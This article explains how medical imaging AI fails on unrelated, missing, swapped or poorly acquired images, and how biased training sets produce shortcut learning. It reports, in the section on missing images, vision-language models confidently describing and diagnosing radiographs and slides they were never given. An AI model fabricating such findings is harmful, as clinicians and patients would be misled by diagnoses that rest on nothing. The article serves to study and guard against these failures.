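One remedy is a gate, a separate classifier that checks whether an image is the right kind before the task model receives it. VUNO's researchers built two gates for fundus photographs and compared them on 61,143 images. The first calculates 39 hand-designed features, such as how circular the retinal area is, whether all the corners are dark and how even the texture is, then passes them to a set of 100 decision trees. The second is ResNet-18, a fairly small neural network that learns its own features from the pixels.

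Both gates achieved an AUROC of 1.000 at every image resolution, on both the internal and the external test images. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so a gate can reach 1.000 and still misclassify images at a fixed threshold. With the threshold fixed at 0.5 and images at half resolution, the gate with hand-made features misclassified 1.5% of the external images, or about 230 of 15,234. At one-eighth resolution it misclassified 0.1%.

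The task was easy in some respects, because fundus photographs are usually round, reddish and surrounded by black, unlike the brain scans, dental images and chest radiographs in the comparison group. The researchers did include some more similar images, such as ultra-wide-field images of the retina, which they counted as non-fundus. But none of the collections they list consists of slit-lamp views or pictures of the outside of the eye, which seem the most likely stray images in an eye clinic. They also acknowledge that their data may not cover fundus photographs taken with handheld devices or smartphones, which a gate might wrongly reject.

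The external test may not be fully independent either. The paper lists two non-fundus sources, a collection of skin-lesion photographs and the colonoscopy collection CVC-Clinic, in both the internal and the external set, but states that the external data was not used in training. Both can be true only if the researchers split each collection between the sets, and even then the images in each collection would come from the same source. All the authors work for VUNO, which sells software for reading fundus photographs, though they declare no competing interests.

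They recommend the hand-made features mainly for speed. At the lowest resolution, this gate took 31 milliseconds per image on an ordinary processor, compared with 183 for ResNet-18. However, loading the image and the network took 173 of those 183 milliseconds, and software that keeps the network in memory would avoid much of this delay. The remaining steps took 10 milliseconds for ResNet-18 and 16 for the hand-made features. The comparison still shows that a simple method can be accurate enough when the right images have such a distinctive shape and colour.

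### When no image arrives

A missing image is the extreme case of an unrelated one, because it gives the model no information about the patient. A classifier such as CheXNet needs an image to run, so a missing file should stop it unless the software substitutes a blank image. A vision-language model can still produce an answer from a typed question alone.

Asadi and colleagues measured how often models confidently describe an image they were never given, which the researchers call a "mirage". Their test set, Phantom-0, has 200 questions about missing images, with ten in each of 20 categories, from medical scans to number plates. One asks what type of fracture is visible in "this chest X-ray". GPT-5 judged the answers, and an answer counted as a mirage if it neither mentioned the missing image nor expressed any doubt.

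All the models tested, including GPT-5, Gemini-3-Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, produced mirages for more than 60% of the questions on average. When Asadi and colleagues added an instruction to base statements on the visual evidence, the rate rose to between 90% and 100% for most models.

These rates are approximate. A refusal on other grounds would count as a mirage if it did not mention the image. Ten questions per category are also too few for a precise medical rate. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently.

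Whether a model detects a missing image also depends on how the question reaches it. Asadi and colleagues sent their questions through developer interfaces (APIs). They found that the companies' own chat apps detected missing images more often, but that this advantage disappeared when the message stated that it had one attachment. A phone app that adds such a line automatically could therefore make the model less likely to detect a failed upload.

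Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini-3-Pro for a final diagnosis from five kinds of non-existent image: a chest radiograph, a brain MRI scan, a tissue slide, a heart tracing and a picture of a mole. They repeated each request 200 times. "Normal" and no diagnosis were among the most common responses, but the model named diseases more often overall. The diseases included melanoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment.

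This bias towards disease may not extend to other models or questions. Asadi and colleagues tested it only on Gemini-3-Pro, and they told the model that an image was attached and asked for a diagnosis, which may have made it more likely to name a disease. In another of their examples, GPT-5 wrote a full report on a non-existent chest radiograph and described no acute abnormality.

When Lotfinia and colleagues removed the radiographs from their yes-or-no questions, the answers were more often "No" than "Yes". Qwen3-VL-32B answered "Yes" to 30.5% of the questions about findings, MedGemma-1.5-4B to 8.1% and Mistral-Small-4-119B to 1.6%. Gemma-4-26B declined to answer any of them. A missing image, like an unrelated one, can therefore cause both false reassurance and false alarms.

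A doctor who reads only the text may have no way to recognize a mirage. When asked which tissue a non-existent slide showed, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle, both in textbook detail. Either answer would look plausible on its own. Ordinary software can catch a missing image more easily than any other faulty input, because it can check that a file is attached before it calls the model. This check would not catch a blank image.

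Felizzi, Riccomi and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Vision Language Models Truly Grounded in Medical Images?*, took 60 questions from an Italian medical examination that require an image and replaced each image with a blank placeholder. Accuracy fell from 83.7% to 81.3% for Gemini 2.0, from 82.8% to 77.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 88.0% to 79.5% for GPT-5-mini. All the models sometimes described features that were not there. For example, GPT-5-mini correctly identified electrodes on a blank "chest radiograph" and described where they lay.

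GPT-4o's accuracy fell much further, from 83.2% to 55.3%. Felizzi and colleagues interpret this drop as the strongest sign that a model was using the images, but they also attribute it largely to GPT-4o refusing to answer. Refusing is the right response to a blank image, so a lower score on this test can mean safer behaviour.

The other models' scores fell only slightly, which suggests that the text often reveals the answer. Asadi and colleagues found the same on six widely used tests of image understanding, three of them medical. Without the images, four leading models kept 70–80% of their usual accuracy on average. Guessing accounts for some of this, since one of the tests consists of yes-or-no questions. But the researchers also trained a small text-only model on 100,000 questions about chest radiographs, without the radiographs. On new questions from the same collection, it outscored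 the leading models and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. A high score on such a test is therefore poor evidence that a model would notice a wrong or missing image.

### Swapping one patient's radiograph for another's

Lotfinia and colleagues tested more directly whether vision-language models use the image. They kept each question the same but replaced the radiograph with another patient's. Some of the new radiographs had the same label for the finding being asked about, so the correct answer stayed the same, while others had the opposite label, so the correct answer changed.

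Three of the vision-language models, Gemma-4-26B, Qwen3-VL-32B and MedGemma-1.5-4B, used the image to some extent. Swapping the image for one with the opposite label changed 53.6% of Gemma-4-26B's correct answers, while swapping it for one with the same label changed 22.3%. For Mistral-Small-4-119B, the figures were 15.0% and 13.6%, so its changes had little to do with the finding. LLaVA-Med-7B, a model designed for medical images, answered "Yes" to every question it answered.

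Gemma-4-26B kept nearly half of its correct answers after an opposite-label swap. Some of these unchanged answers must be ordinary errors in interpreting the new radiograph, because the model's accuracy was only 68.8% on the full set of 2,548 questions. The result therefore does not establish that the model ignored the image half the time.

Accuracy alone would not have revealed these differences. Lotfinia and colleagues used MedGemma-27B-text, which receives only the question, as a control, and it scored 55.3%, more than LLaVA-Med-7B (47.9%) and Mistral-Small-4-119B (46.6%). On a group of questions where the finding was always present, it scored 91.8%, more than Gemma-4-26B, because it answered "Yes" to almost every question. On a balanced set of 200 cases, two radiologists scored 86.0% and 82.0%, while the systems scored between 50.0% and 73.0%.

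In a hospital, a swap like this would be a more dangerous filing error than the misfiled knee. Another patient's chest radiograph is the kind of image a chest model was trained on, so an OOD detector has no basis for flagging it. A radiologist who opens it will also see an ordinary chest, and may discover the error only by comparing it with the patient's earlier images or medical history.

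## Images acquired or prepared incorrectly

Unlike unrelated images, most incorrectly acquired images keep some of the information that the model needs. For example, a slightly blurred chest radiograph still shows the lungs, so the model's output is still informative but becomes less reliable as the blur gets worse. This problem is harder to notice than a misfiled knee radiograph because both the image and the output may look plausible.

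### Lateral views and bedside radiographs

A frontal chest radiograph shows the lungs side by side with the heart between them, whereas a lateral one shows the lungs overlapping, with the spine along one side of the image. A model trained on frontal views may therefore mistake normal overlapping structures on a lateral view for disease, or miss disease that looks different from the side.

Lateral views also end up in training sets by mistake. *CheXNet*'s training images came from ChestX-ray14, a collection of supposedly frontal radiographs. *Outlier Detection in Large Radiological Datasets using UMAP* (2024) used a map of this collection, in which images with similar features lie close together, to find 92 lateral views. They make up less than 0.1% of the collection, probably too few for a model to learn much about lateral views.

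Karimi, Farnia and Bae (2025), in *Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Shifts in Chest X-ray Imaging*, built a detector for lateral views from a generative adversarial network (GAN). A GAN consists of two networks that train against each other. A generator turns lists of random numbers into artificial images, and a discriminator learns to tell these from real ones. To check a new image, the method searches for the list of numbers that makes the generator's output match the image as closely as possible, pixel by pixel. Because Karimi and colleagues trained their GAN only on frontal radiographs, its closest output to a lateral view should still be a poor imitation. A statistical test then compares the output with the new image, and the method flags the image if the p-value is below 0.05.

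At its best setting, the GAN detector caught 95% of lateral views and flagged no frontal ones, an accuracy of 97.5%. A much simpler method based on the edges in the image reached 83%. Every image the GAN flagged was lateral, so its precision was 100%. The paper's conclusion calls this 100% detection, but the GAN missed 5% of lateral views. At that rate, about 466 of the 9,326 lateral views that Mitsuyama and colleagues counted at the Japanese hospital would reach a model meant for frontal views.

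Even 97.5% accuracy may be optimistic. Karimi and colleagues appear to have used results on the test images to choose how close the imitation must be before the test, and accuracy fell to 82.5% when they loosened that setting. They do not state how many images they tested. A GAN may also be unnecessary. Lateral views are a predictable mistake and hospitals have plenty of them, so a developer can train an ordinary classifier on labelled examples of both views, as Mitsuyama and colleagues did.

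Some unfamiliar views are intentional. For a standard frontal radiograph, the patient stands with the chest against the detector, and the X-rays enter through the back. A patient who cannot stand is imaged in bed, with the detector behind the back and the X-ray tube in front, usually closer than normal.

The heart looks bigger in a chest X-ray taken at the bedside than in one taken with the patient standing. X-rays spread out from a point, so the magnification of a body part equals the distance from the tube to the detector divided by the distance from the tube to that part. If the tube is 180 cm from the detector and 172 cm from a standing patient's heart, the heart appears about 5% larger than it is. At the bedside, with distances of 100 cm and 85 cm, it appears about 18% larger. A model trained only on X-rays of standing patients could therefore report that a normal heart is enlarged when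 given a bedside X-ray.

A bedside radiograph can be out of distribution even when the radiographer has followed correct practice. ChestX-ray14 contains both kinds of frontal view, which form two large, separate clusters on the map, so bedside radiographs are in-distribution for a model trained on the whole collection. Cao's division counts changes in acquisition protocol as incorrect acquisition, so bedside radiographs would fall into that category for a model trained without them. Calling them "incorrectly acquired" is misleading, because repeating the exposure would produce the same kind of image and give the patient more radiation. The developer needs to add bedside radiographs to the training set or tell hospitals that the model does not cover them. The second option would leave out patients who cannot stand, who are often the sickest.

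### Blur, motion and exposure

Blur mixes each pixel with its neighbours. If a thin bright line crosses a dark background, a row of pixels across it might have the values 0, 0, 1, 0, 0. Replacing each value with the average of itself and its two neighbours gives 0, 0.33, 0.33, 0.33, 0, so the line becomes wider and a third as bright. A broad bright area would change only at its edges. Blur therefore removes fine detail first, such as the thin line at the edge of a collapsed lung or the texture of a cell nucleus. If the patient moves during the exposure, the image blurs in a similar way along the direction of movement.

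Wrong exposure shifts pixel values up or down, and it destroys information when the values reach either end of the scale. If two tissues have brightness values of 0.85 and 0.95 on a scale from 0 to 1 and an error adds 0.2 to both, the file stores both as 1, and no later correction can separate them.

Schömig-Markiefka, Pryalukhin and colleagues (2021), in *Quality control stress test for deep learning-based diagnostic model in digital pathology*, measured how much such defects affect a model's performance. Their model classifies small squares of prostate tissue, about 0.15 mm across, as tumour, benign gland or other benign tissue. They assembled six sets of 120,000 squares from four institutions and added 12 kinds of defect or alteration by computer, one at a time and at increasing strengths. They used only squares that the model had classified correctly before these changes, so its F1 score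 started at 1.0 in every set. This makes losses easy to see, but it excludes any squares whose classification a defect would have corrected.

The model missed 2,476 of 50,000 tumour squares (5.0%) with a mild blur that pathologists still considered tolerable, and it missed more as the blur increased. An image can therefore be too blurred for a model even when it looks good enough to an expert. Performance also fell slightly with small changes in brightness and contrast, and fell further with larger ones.

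At a stronger level of blur, the missed squares tended to contain a single tumour gland or less, or tumour that closely resembled healthy tissue. Missing 5% of tumour squares may not change the diagnosis of a large cancer, which fills many squares, but the model could miss a small cancer altogether. Schömig-Markiefka and colleagues consider missed tumours worse than false alarms, because a pathologist will normally check the areas that the model highlights but gets no alert about a tumour it misses.

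### Cropping, rotation and file errors

Cropping removes any disease in the part of the image that is cut off. If pneumonia lies in the missing corner of a chest radiograph, a model can classify the remaining pixels correctly and still miss the disease. Rotation keeps nearly all the information but changes its orientation. In the prostate test, the F1 score stayed above 0.976 under random rotations. An upside-down image could reduce a chest model's performance more, because chest radiographs, unlike microscope images of tissue, have a natural top.

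Such errors occur in real archives. *Generative Modeling for Interpretable Anomaly Detection in Medical Imaging* describes how researchers searched 64,373 chest radiographs from a public collection and selected by hand up to 250 unusual images of each kind. They reached this limit for images with inverted greyscale, images altered by an edge filter, images with the ribs hidden, and images in which at least half of one lung was absent. They also selected 23 images in which the head was not at the top and 13 that showed no anatomy. Some of the processing was probably deliberate, since hiding the ribs can help a radiologist see the lungs.

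Greyscale inversion swaps black and white. A radiologist can still read the result, but the model receives very different numbers. Before an image enters a model, software usually standardizes the pixels by subtracting the mean brightness of the training images and dividing by their standard deviation, which measures how much the brightness varies. Suppose brightness runs from 0 (black) to 1 (white), the mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.25. A pixel of 0.8, perhaps part of a rib, enters the model as (0.8 − 0.5)/0.25 = +1.2. After inversion, its brightness is 0.2 and it enters as (0.2 − 0.5)/0.25 = −1.2.

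With these settings, inversion reverses the sign of every pixel. The first layer multiplies the pixels by its weights and adds up the results, so a sum of +3 becomes −3 (ignoring any constant that the layer adds). Many networks then replace negative numbers with zero. A part of the layer that gave a large positive output at the edge of a rib now outputs zero there, while other parts give positive outputs where they would normally give zero. The later layers receive combinations of values unlike those in training, but the last layer still outputs a diagnosis.

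Software can swap black and white in an image if it misreads the file. A DICOM file has a field that specifies whether the lowest pixel value means black or white. If software ignores this field, it reads images from some machines correctly and inverts those from others.

Another file error affects the range of brightness. Many scanners store each pixel as a whole number from 0 to 4,095. If software divides these values by 65,535, the maximum of a larger scale, even pure white becomes about 0.06. After standardization, the pixel values run from −2 to about −1.75 instead of from −2 to +2. The model then receives an almost uniformly black image, though the radiologist's viewing program may display the same file correctly. *Outlier Detection in Large Radiological Datasets using UMAP* found radiographs with a faulty brightness range in CheXpert, another widely used collection, as well as images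 with noise and block-shaped artefacts.

If someone identifies the error, software can correct an inversion, a rotation by a multiple of 90 degrees or a wrong scale without a new exposure, but it cannot restore a cropped lung or detail lost to blur.

Heavy file compression also discards detail. Schömig-Markiefka and colleagues lowered the JPEG quality setting from 80%, a common standard for slide scanners. The F1 score stayed above 0.95 down to a setting of 15%, then dropped suddenly.

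Some models tolerate large changes in how an image is captured. *Development and External Validation of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Method* describes a chest model, developed with 795,055 radiographs from four countries, that remained robust on smartphone photographs of radiographs on computer screens. Such photographs could easily count as badly prepared, but a detector that rejected all of them would wrongly reject many images this model can handle.

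### Dirt, ink and folded tissue

Histology slides are physical objects, so they pick up defects that radiographs do not. Dust and scratches leave dark spots, and a stray fibre can cover some cells and put the area around it out of focus. In the prostate test, simulated fibres lowered the F1 score to as low as 0.92, while fingerprint grease, which is nearly transparent, did much less harm.

Heat maps suggested that these objects mainly hid the tissue and that the model did not use them as evidence. Stretched tissue and altered staining seemed instead to change the features the model relied on. Stretching caused the most false positives for tumour.

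Schömig-Markiefka and colleagues did not test folds, which are hard to simulate, or pen marks, which they consider rare in diagnostic work because laboratories scan the slides before pathologists receive them. However, *Automated quality assessment of large digitised histology cohorts by artificial intelligence* links ink to many of the unusable areas in The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), an older collection often used to train pathology models.

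*GrandQC* (Weng, Seper and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool that checks a slide for defects before the diagnostic model analyses it. One network separates tissue from background. A second labels each part of the tissue as clean or as affected by a fold, pen mark, air bubble, dark spot, foreign object or poor focus. The diagnostic model can then skip the affected areas and still use the rest of the slide.

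The researchers tested the tool on 318 slides with defects that a technician had produced deliberately. They used the Dice score to compare the tool's map of clean tissue with one drawn by experts. The score is twice the area of overlap divided by the sum of the two areas. If each map covered 100 mm² and they shared 93 mm², the score would be 0.93. The tool scored between 0.919 and 0.938, depending on the magnification.

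Weng and colleagues also checked whether the tool prevented wrong diagnoses. Defects had led existing cancer models to report tumour in 7 of 33 benign regions of bowel tissue and 18 of 105 benign regions of lung tissue. Masking the defects with the tool eliminated all of these false alarms. In another example, a cell-counting program had detected nonexistent cells in a tissue fold and labelled them as tumour or other epithelial cells.

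However, masking a defect cannot reveal the tissue under it. If a fold covers the only tumour on a slide, the model will miss it with or without the mask. Weng and colleagues therefore suggest that a pathologist may need to review slides with large masked areas.

The tool can also mislabel disease as a defect. Melanoma often contains dark pigment, which an early version labelled as an air bubble. Weng and colleagues added melanoma slides to the training set, but the error still occurred in some heavily pigmented melanomas of the eye, where the mask would hide the cancer. They recommend ignoring the air-bubble label for such slides, which requires someone to know that the patient may have melanoma.

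### Why errors cluster

Image defects are rarely spread evenly across hospitals. When Weng and colleagues applied their tool to slides from 19 pathology departments, the amount and type of defect varied widely. Folds depend on how a laboratory cuts tissue, and air bubbles depend on how it mounts the slides. The cleanest slides came from a research collection prepared with unusual care, so a model tested on such a collection may do worse on routine slides. In a separate comparison, two scanners digitized the same slides, and one left many more areas out of focus.

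Scanners also leave their own patterns of colour and brightness. Schömig-Markiefka and colleagues had the slides of 51 patients scanned on three machines. After they standardized the staining colours, images from the same scanner still resembled one another in the model's internal features.

One person's choice of scanner settings can also affect a model's accuracy. In the prostate test, one of the six sets lost an unusual amount of accuracy when the researchers increased brightness and contrast. They found that the operator of that set's scanner had adjusted it by eye, while the other scanners used the manufacturer's settings.

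Average accuracy can hide errors that cluster at one hospital. If a model is 95% accurate at nine hospitals and 70% accurate at a tenth with a badly adjusted scanner, and all ten send the same number of images, its overall accuracy is 92.5%, which gives little indication of the problem at the tenth. Errors from one machine also tend to repeat, so the model may misread a second image from the same scanner in the same way as the first.

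### Refused images in Thai eye clinics

A gate can also reject images of the right kind if their quality is too poor. An early field study in Thailand showed how much trouble a strict gate can cause. For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed nurses at 11 clinics that used a Google model to detect diabetic retinopathy, a retinal disease that can lead to blindness.

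Before the model was introduced, nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the images to a specialist elsewhere, which could take up to ten weeks. The model could in principle return a result in less than ten minutes, but its developers had trained it on high-quality images and designed it to reject any below a quality threshold. It rejected more than a fifth of the images, according to *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab*, an article in MIT Technology Review. Nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and some images were blurred or had dark areas.

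At first, every patient with a refused image had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day. This was hard for people who had no car or could not easily take time off work. The nurses were frustrated, especially when they believed a refused image showed no disease, and they sometimes wasted time retaking or editing images.

During the study, the researchers changed the procedure so that eye specialists reviewed the refused images together with the patients' medical records, and only patients who needed a referral had to travel (Beede, 2020, *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*). This helped without requiring a change to the model or its threshold. The choice of threshold depends on how harmful each of the two kinds of error is relative to the other.

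A larger Thai study, *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, followed 7,651 patients between December 2018 and March 2020. The clinics referred 2,412 of them (31.5%) for ungradable images, retinopathy, swelling of the retina or poor eyesight, so this figure is not a refusal rate.

### Ungradable images in recent field studies

More recent studies have found the opposite fault, gates that accept too many images. Krogh, Ørskov and colleagues (2026), in *The diagnostic accuracy of AI-assisted diabetic retinopathy screening in primary care*, tested commercial software at ten Danish general practices. The software can flag an image as too poor to analyse, but it flagged none, although at least one of two human checkers judged 68 of the same images (18.6%) ungradable.

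The effect of poor images on the diagnosis is uncertain because few patients had retinopathy. Across all 336 images, the software detected retinopathy in 14 of the 19 images of affected eyes (73.7%). Without the poor images, it detected 12 of 15 (80.0%). The difference comes from four poor images of affected eyes, and the software detected retinopathy in two of them.

An Indian study had a similar result. In *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings*, human graders judged 50 of 686 eyes (7.3%) ungradable, but the software rejected only four of them. It accepted the other 46 (92%), as well as every gradable eye.

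Of the 50 ungradable eyes, 21 had a cataract, a clouding of the lens. A cataract scatters light on its way to and from the retina, which makes the photograph blurred or dim even when it is taken correctly. Diabetes makes cataracts more likely, so some of the people who most need the test are also the hardest to photograph.

Sam, Rizwan and colleagues (2026), in *Real-world validation of an AI-based non-mydriatic fundus camera*, found this problem on a larger scale at a hospital in Liberia. Staff used a smartphone-based camera without eye drops to widen the pupil. They could not obtain adequate images from 232 of 1,589 adults, nearly always because of a dense cataract. Human graders could not assess either eye in 159 (11.7%) of the remaining 1,357. In total, about a quarter of the adults had no usable image.

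Of the 80 people who already knew they had diabetes, 28 (35%) had no gradable eye, compared with about 10% of the others. Age may explain part of the gap, since those with known diabetes were about 15 years older than the average participant. Recorded cataracts were about equally common in the gradable and ungradable groups, probably because the researchers had already excluded the densest cataracts.

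The software identified 10 of the 11 people with retinopathy serious enough for referral, but this result covers only people with at least one gradable eye. Eight of the 11 were among the 52 people with known diabetes and a gradable eye. If retinopathy this serious was equally common among the 28 whose eyes nobody could grade, about four more people had it, and the number could be higher if the disease made their eyes harder to photograph.

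Sam and colleagues referred people to an eye clinic if staff could not obtain a good image or found a problem that needed further examination. They did not count ungradable images as negative. Of the 739 people referred, only 218 (29.5%) attended and completed the examination. Rejecting an ungradable image is safer than wrongly reporting "no retinopathy", but a patient who never reaches the clinic has still not been checked for the disease.

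Published accuracy figures often leave out patients whose images can't be graded. *Artificial Intelligence improves follow-up appointment uptake for diabetic retinal assessment* cites an earlier review of retinopathy software in low- and middle-income countries, which found that nearly 31 studies had excluded ungradable images from their results. Those results apply only to people whose eyes could be photographed clearly enough to grade.

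## How selection distorts a training set

Leaving out ungradable images distorts a training set much as it distorts a published accuracy figure, because the remaining images no longer represent all the patients. Developers make several similar choices when they assemble a training set, and doctors make others before developers see any images.

### The selection formula

Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, describe selection with an indicator S, which is 1 for a case that enters the training set and 0 for a case that does not. The patients a model is meant for follow the distribution P(x,y) of images and labels. The training set is a sample from P(x,y | S=1), the distribution among selected cases only. Bayes' rule connects the two:

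P(x,y | S=1) = P(S=1 | x,y) × P(x,y) / P(S=1)

The denominator is the share of all cases that enter the training set. It is the same for every image, so P(x,y | S=1) is proportional to P(S=1 | x,y) × P(x,y). P(S=1 | x,y) is the chance that a case with this image and this label is selected. If that chance is equal for all cases, the training set is a fair sample. Castro and colleagues expect this to be rare unless researchers design the data collection carefully.

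If some kind of case has no chance of being selected, the training set will contain none, however common such cases are in the hospital. The missing cases may be patients from one group, such as children, or patients with a particular disease. Castro and colleagues warn that there is no guarantee of how a model will perform on kinds of variation that its training data lack.

If an image's chance of entering the training set is above zero but depends on its label, the training set will have the wrong proportion of each label. Suppose 10,000 chest radiographs include 1,000 with pneumonia, and a developer keeps all of these but only 1,000 of the other 9,000. Suppose also that a faint shadow is four times as common with pneumonia as without it. In the training set, 80% of the images with this shadow show pneumonia, but in the hospital only about 31% do. A model that has learned the training proportions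 will give probabilities of pneumonia that are much too high for the hospital's patients.

This distortion is fairly easy to correct, because pneumonia looks the same in the training set as in the hospital. A developer who knows the true prevalence can weight each training case by its label's share in the hospital divided by that label's share in the training set. Here the weights are 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 for pneumonia and 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 for the other images.

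Selection can also depend on the image alone, as when a developer discards dark images regardless of diagnosis. The relation between image and diagnosis is unchanged for the kinds of image that remain, but the model trains too much on some kinds and too little on others.

Selection that depends on both the image and the label can create an association that does not exist among the patients. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have a lung disease, 100 have a pacemaker, and 10 have both, so the disease is equally common in patients with and without a pacemaker. A doctor builds a collection of interesting radiographs and keeps all 190 images that show the disease, a pacemaker or both. Only 10 of the 100 pacemaker images show the disease, but all 90 of the others do. A model trained on this collection could learn that a chest without a pacemaker is diseased, and in the hospital this rule would be wrong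 for 810 of the 900 patients who have no pacemaker.

Statisticians call this effect Berkson's paradox. Castro and colleagues consider it harder to correct than the other distortions, because correcting it depends on knowing how the selection worked.

They also distinguish selection, in which the training cases come from the same population as the patients the model will serve, from dataset shift, in which something external differs, such as the scanner or the age of the local population. In practice the two overlap, because a developer who chooses which hospitals supply images is also selecting patients.

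### Where selection enters

Selection often begins with a referral. In an example from Castro and colleagues, a developer who wants reliable labels for photographs of skin lesions uses only lesions that a laboratory has examined after a biopsy. Doctors biopsy only lesions that look suspicious, so the training set contains few ordinary moles. It also lacks melanomas that looked harmless, which are the ones doctors would most want help identifying.

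COVID-19 research has similar gaps. The training radiographs for *An automated COVID-19 triage pipeline using artificial intelligence* came only from an emergency department, which the researchers list as a limitation. *Machine learning is the key to diagnose COVID-19*, a study of models that use clinical and laboratory measurements, included only hospitalized patients, so it left out people with few symptoms.

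Inclusion criteria remove further groups, usually for a sensible reason. *RoentMod*, which describes a tool that edits chest radiographs to reveal shortcuts, kept only adults and frontal views from PadChest, reducing the number of patients from 67,625 to 59,085. Leaving out children is harmless if a hospital uses the resulting model only for adults.

Removing poor images from a training set can also remove patients who are hard to image, such as those who can't hold their breath. In *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) excluded PadChest images labelled "suboptimal study", among others. That is reasonable for an experiment, but a clinical model trained only on good images will lack examples of hard-to-image patients, just as an eye model can lack examples of patients with cataracts.

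Difficult cases can also drop out because they have no clear label. The CheXpert collection marks a finding as "uncertain" if the written report neither confirms nor excludes it. *Medical foundation models converge less under label supervision* (2026) excluded every frontal CheXpert radiograph with an uncertain label for any of five findings, which removed 33,351 radiographs (about 17%) and left 157,878. If a developer removes such images from both the training and the test set, the test becomes easier than hospital work, where radiologists cannot skip ambiguous cases.

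Developers pool public collections to get enough images. If one collection supplies most of the diseased cases and another most of the healthy ones, a model could use any difference between the collections as a shortcut to the diagnosis.

### A model that learns age instead of disease

In an extreme case, a developer collects 1,000 radiographs of adults with a lung disease from one hospital and 1,000 of healthy children from another. P(S=1 | x,y) is then zero for healthy adults and for children with the disease.

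Two rules fit these images perfectly. One uses signs of disease in the lungs, and the other uses age, which shows in the size of the chest and the development of the bones. Both reduce the training loss equally, but age may be easier to learn because it affects the whole image, while the disease may affect only a small part of one lung.

If the developer sets aside 400 of the images at random for testing, the rule "adult means diseased" classifies all 400 correctly. A hospital then uses the model on 1,000 adults, of whom 10% have the disease. The model flags all 1,000 and is wrong about 900, so its accuracy is 10%. Because it still finds all 100 diseased adults, a report that gave only the share of diseased patients detected would show 100%. The same model would miss every case at a children's hospital.

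More images from the same two hospitals would not help, because none would show healthy adults. Adding images of healthy adults would help, but a few may not be enough. With 100 in the training set, the age rule would still be right for 2,000 of 2,100 images (about 95%), and a model could keep it as its main rule while learning some exceptions.

### COVID-19 models in 2020

Something similar happened in the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic. Researchers had few radiographs of the new disease and needed images of other patients for comparison. Many used a public collection of 5,856 children's radiographs from a hospital in Guangzhou, China, which *Explanatory Analysis and Rectification of the Pitfalls in COVID-19 Datasets* (2021) describes as one of the main open sources of pneumonia images.

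*Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate* (Roberts, Driggs and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 61 studies that presented models for diagnosing COVID-19 or predicting its course. Sixteen used the Guangzhou collection as a comparison group, often without mentioning that the children in it were aged one to five. Roberts said in a University of Cambridge statement that a model trained on such data could only usefully distinguish children from adults. The reviewers did not test the models themselves, so the review does not establish how much each one relied on age.

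Roberts and colleagues concluded that none of the models was fit for clinical use. They found a high risk of bias in the choice of patients in 45 of the 61 studies. In 47 of the studies, the researchers had tested their model only on images from the same source as the training set, which would not expose a shortcut.

Pooling also made it hard to know what a collection contained. Roberts and colleagues use the term "Frankenstein datasets" for collections assembled from others and redistributed under a new name. The same image can then appear in both the training and the test set. One study reported testing its model on external data, but the external collection included both collections used for training.

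Many early COVID-19 images came from figures in scientific papers, which are likely to show unusual or severe cases. A model trained on these images may do worse in the early stages of the disease, when a diagnosis is most useful.

COVIDx, a widely used pooled collection, had several of these faults. According to *The pitfalls of using open data to develop deep learning solutions* (2021), nearly all the children in it were in the group without COVID-19, and COVID-19 images from one source consistently contained disk-shaped markers. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* later used networks that were each built to look for one possible shortcut. If such a network can separate the COVID-19 images from the others, the collection contains that shortcut. The paper found that sharpness and contrast both revealed the diagnosis in COVIDx, but not in three collections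 that medical professionals had curated.

A model does not necessarily use a shortcut that exists in its training data. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) investigated whether models do so by training networks the same way as the published ones. Their first training collection combined 408 COVID-19 radiographs from publications and websites with images from ChestX-ray14, which predates the pandemic. Every systematic difference between the two sources therefore matched the diagnosis perfectly.

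The networks did well on new images from the same sources but lost half their predictive performance on radiographs from the Valencia region of Spain. DeGrave and colleagues also trained networks on the Spanish images. They expected fewer shortcuts because the positive and negative cases came from the same region, but these networks also did well on images from their own sources and poorly on the other collection. The negative cases in the Spanish collection came from one hospital and the positive ones from several, at different times.

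DeGrave and colleagues ruled out some other explanations for the drop in performance. Simpler networks lost as much performance, and the loss persisted when the researchers counted a Spanish radiograph as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19. However, a model that relies on real signs of disease can also do worse on images from unfamiliar equipment, so the drop alone does not prove that a model uses a shortcut.

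Their experiments with altered images are more direct evidence. When they swapped the side markers between a COVID-19 radiograph and a negative one, the predicted odds of COVID-19 were multiplied by about a million for the negative image and divided by about 280 for the positive one. Swapping random patches of the same size nearly always had less effect. Moving the shoulders to the top corners of a negative image, where they tended to be in the COVID-19 images, multiplied the odds by about 700. These figures come from single examples, so they show that the networks used these features but not how much they relied on them on average.

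The networks had probably learned some real signs too, because heat maps sometimes highlighted the lungs. DeGrave and colleagues estimated that these signs accounted for only a minority of the networks' performance.

### Shortcuts in newer models

*A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* cites evidence that shortcut learning is not limited to COVID-19 or to certain types of network, and that more data do not necessarily prevent it. A well-known example involves the chest drain, a tube that lets out the air around a collapsed lung. Doctors usually insert it after diagnosing a pneumothorax, so a drain on a radiograph is a strong clue to the label. But a model meant to find new cases will mostly receive images taken before a drain is inserted.

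Pedersen and colleagues cite a study in which a network trained on ChestX-ray14 detected pneumothorax with an AUROC of 0.940 on images with drains and 0.770 on images without them. The network therefore did worse on untreated patients, who need the diagnosis most.

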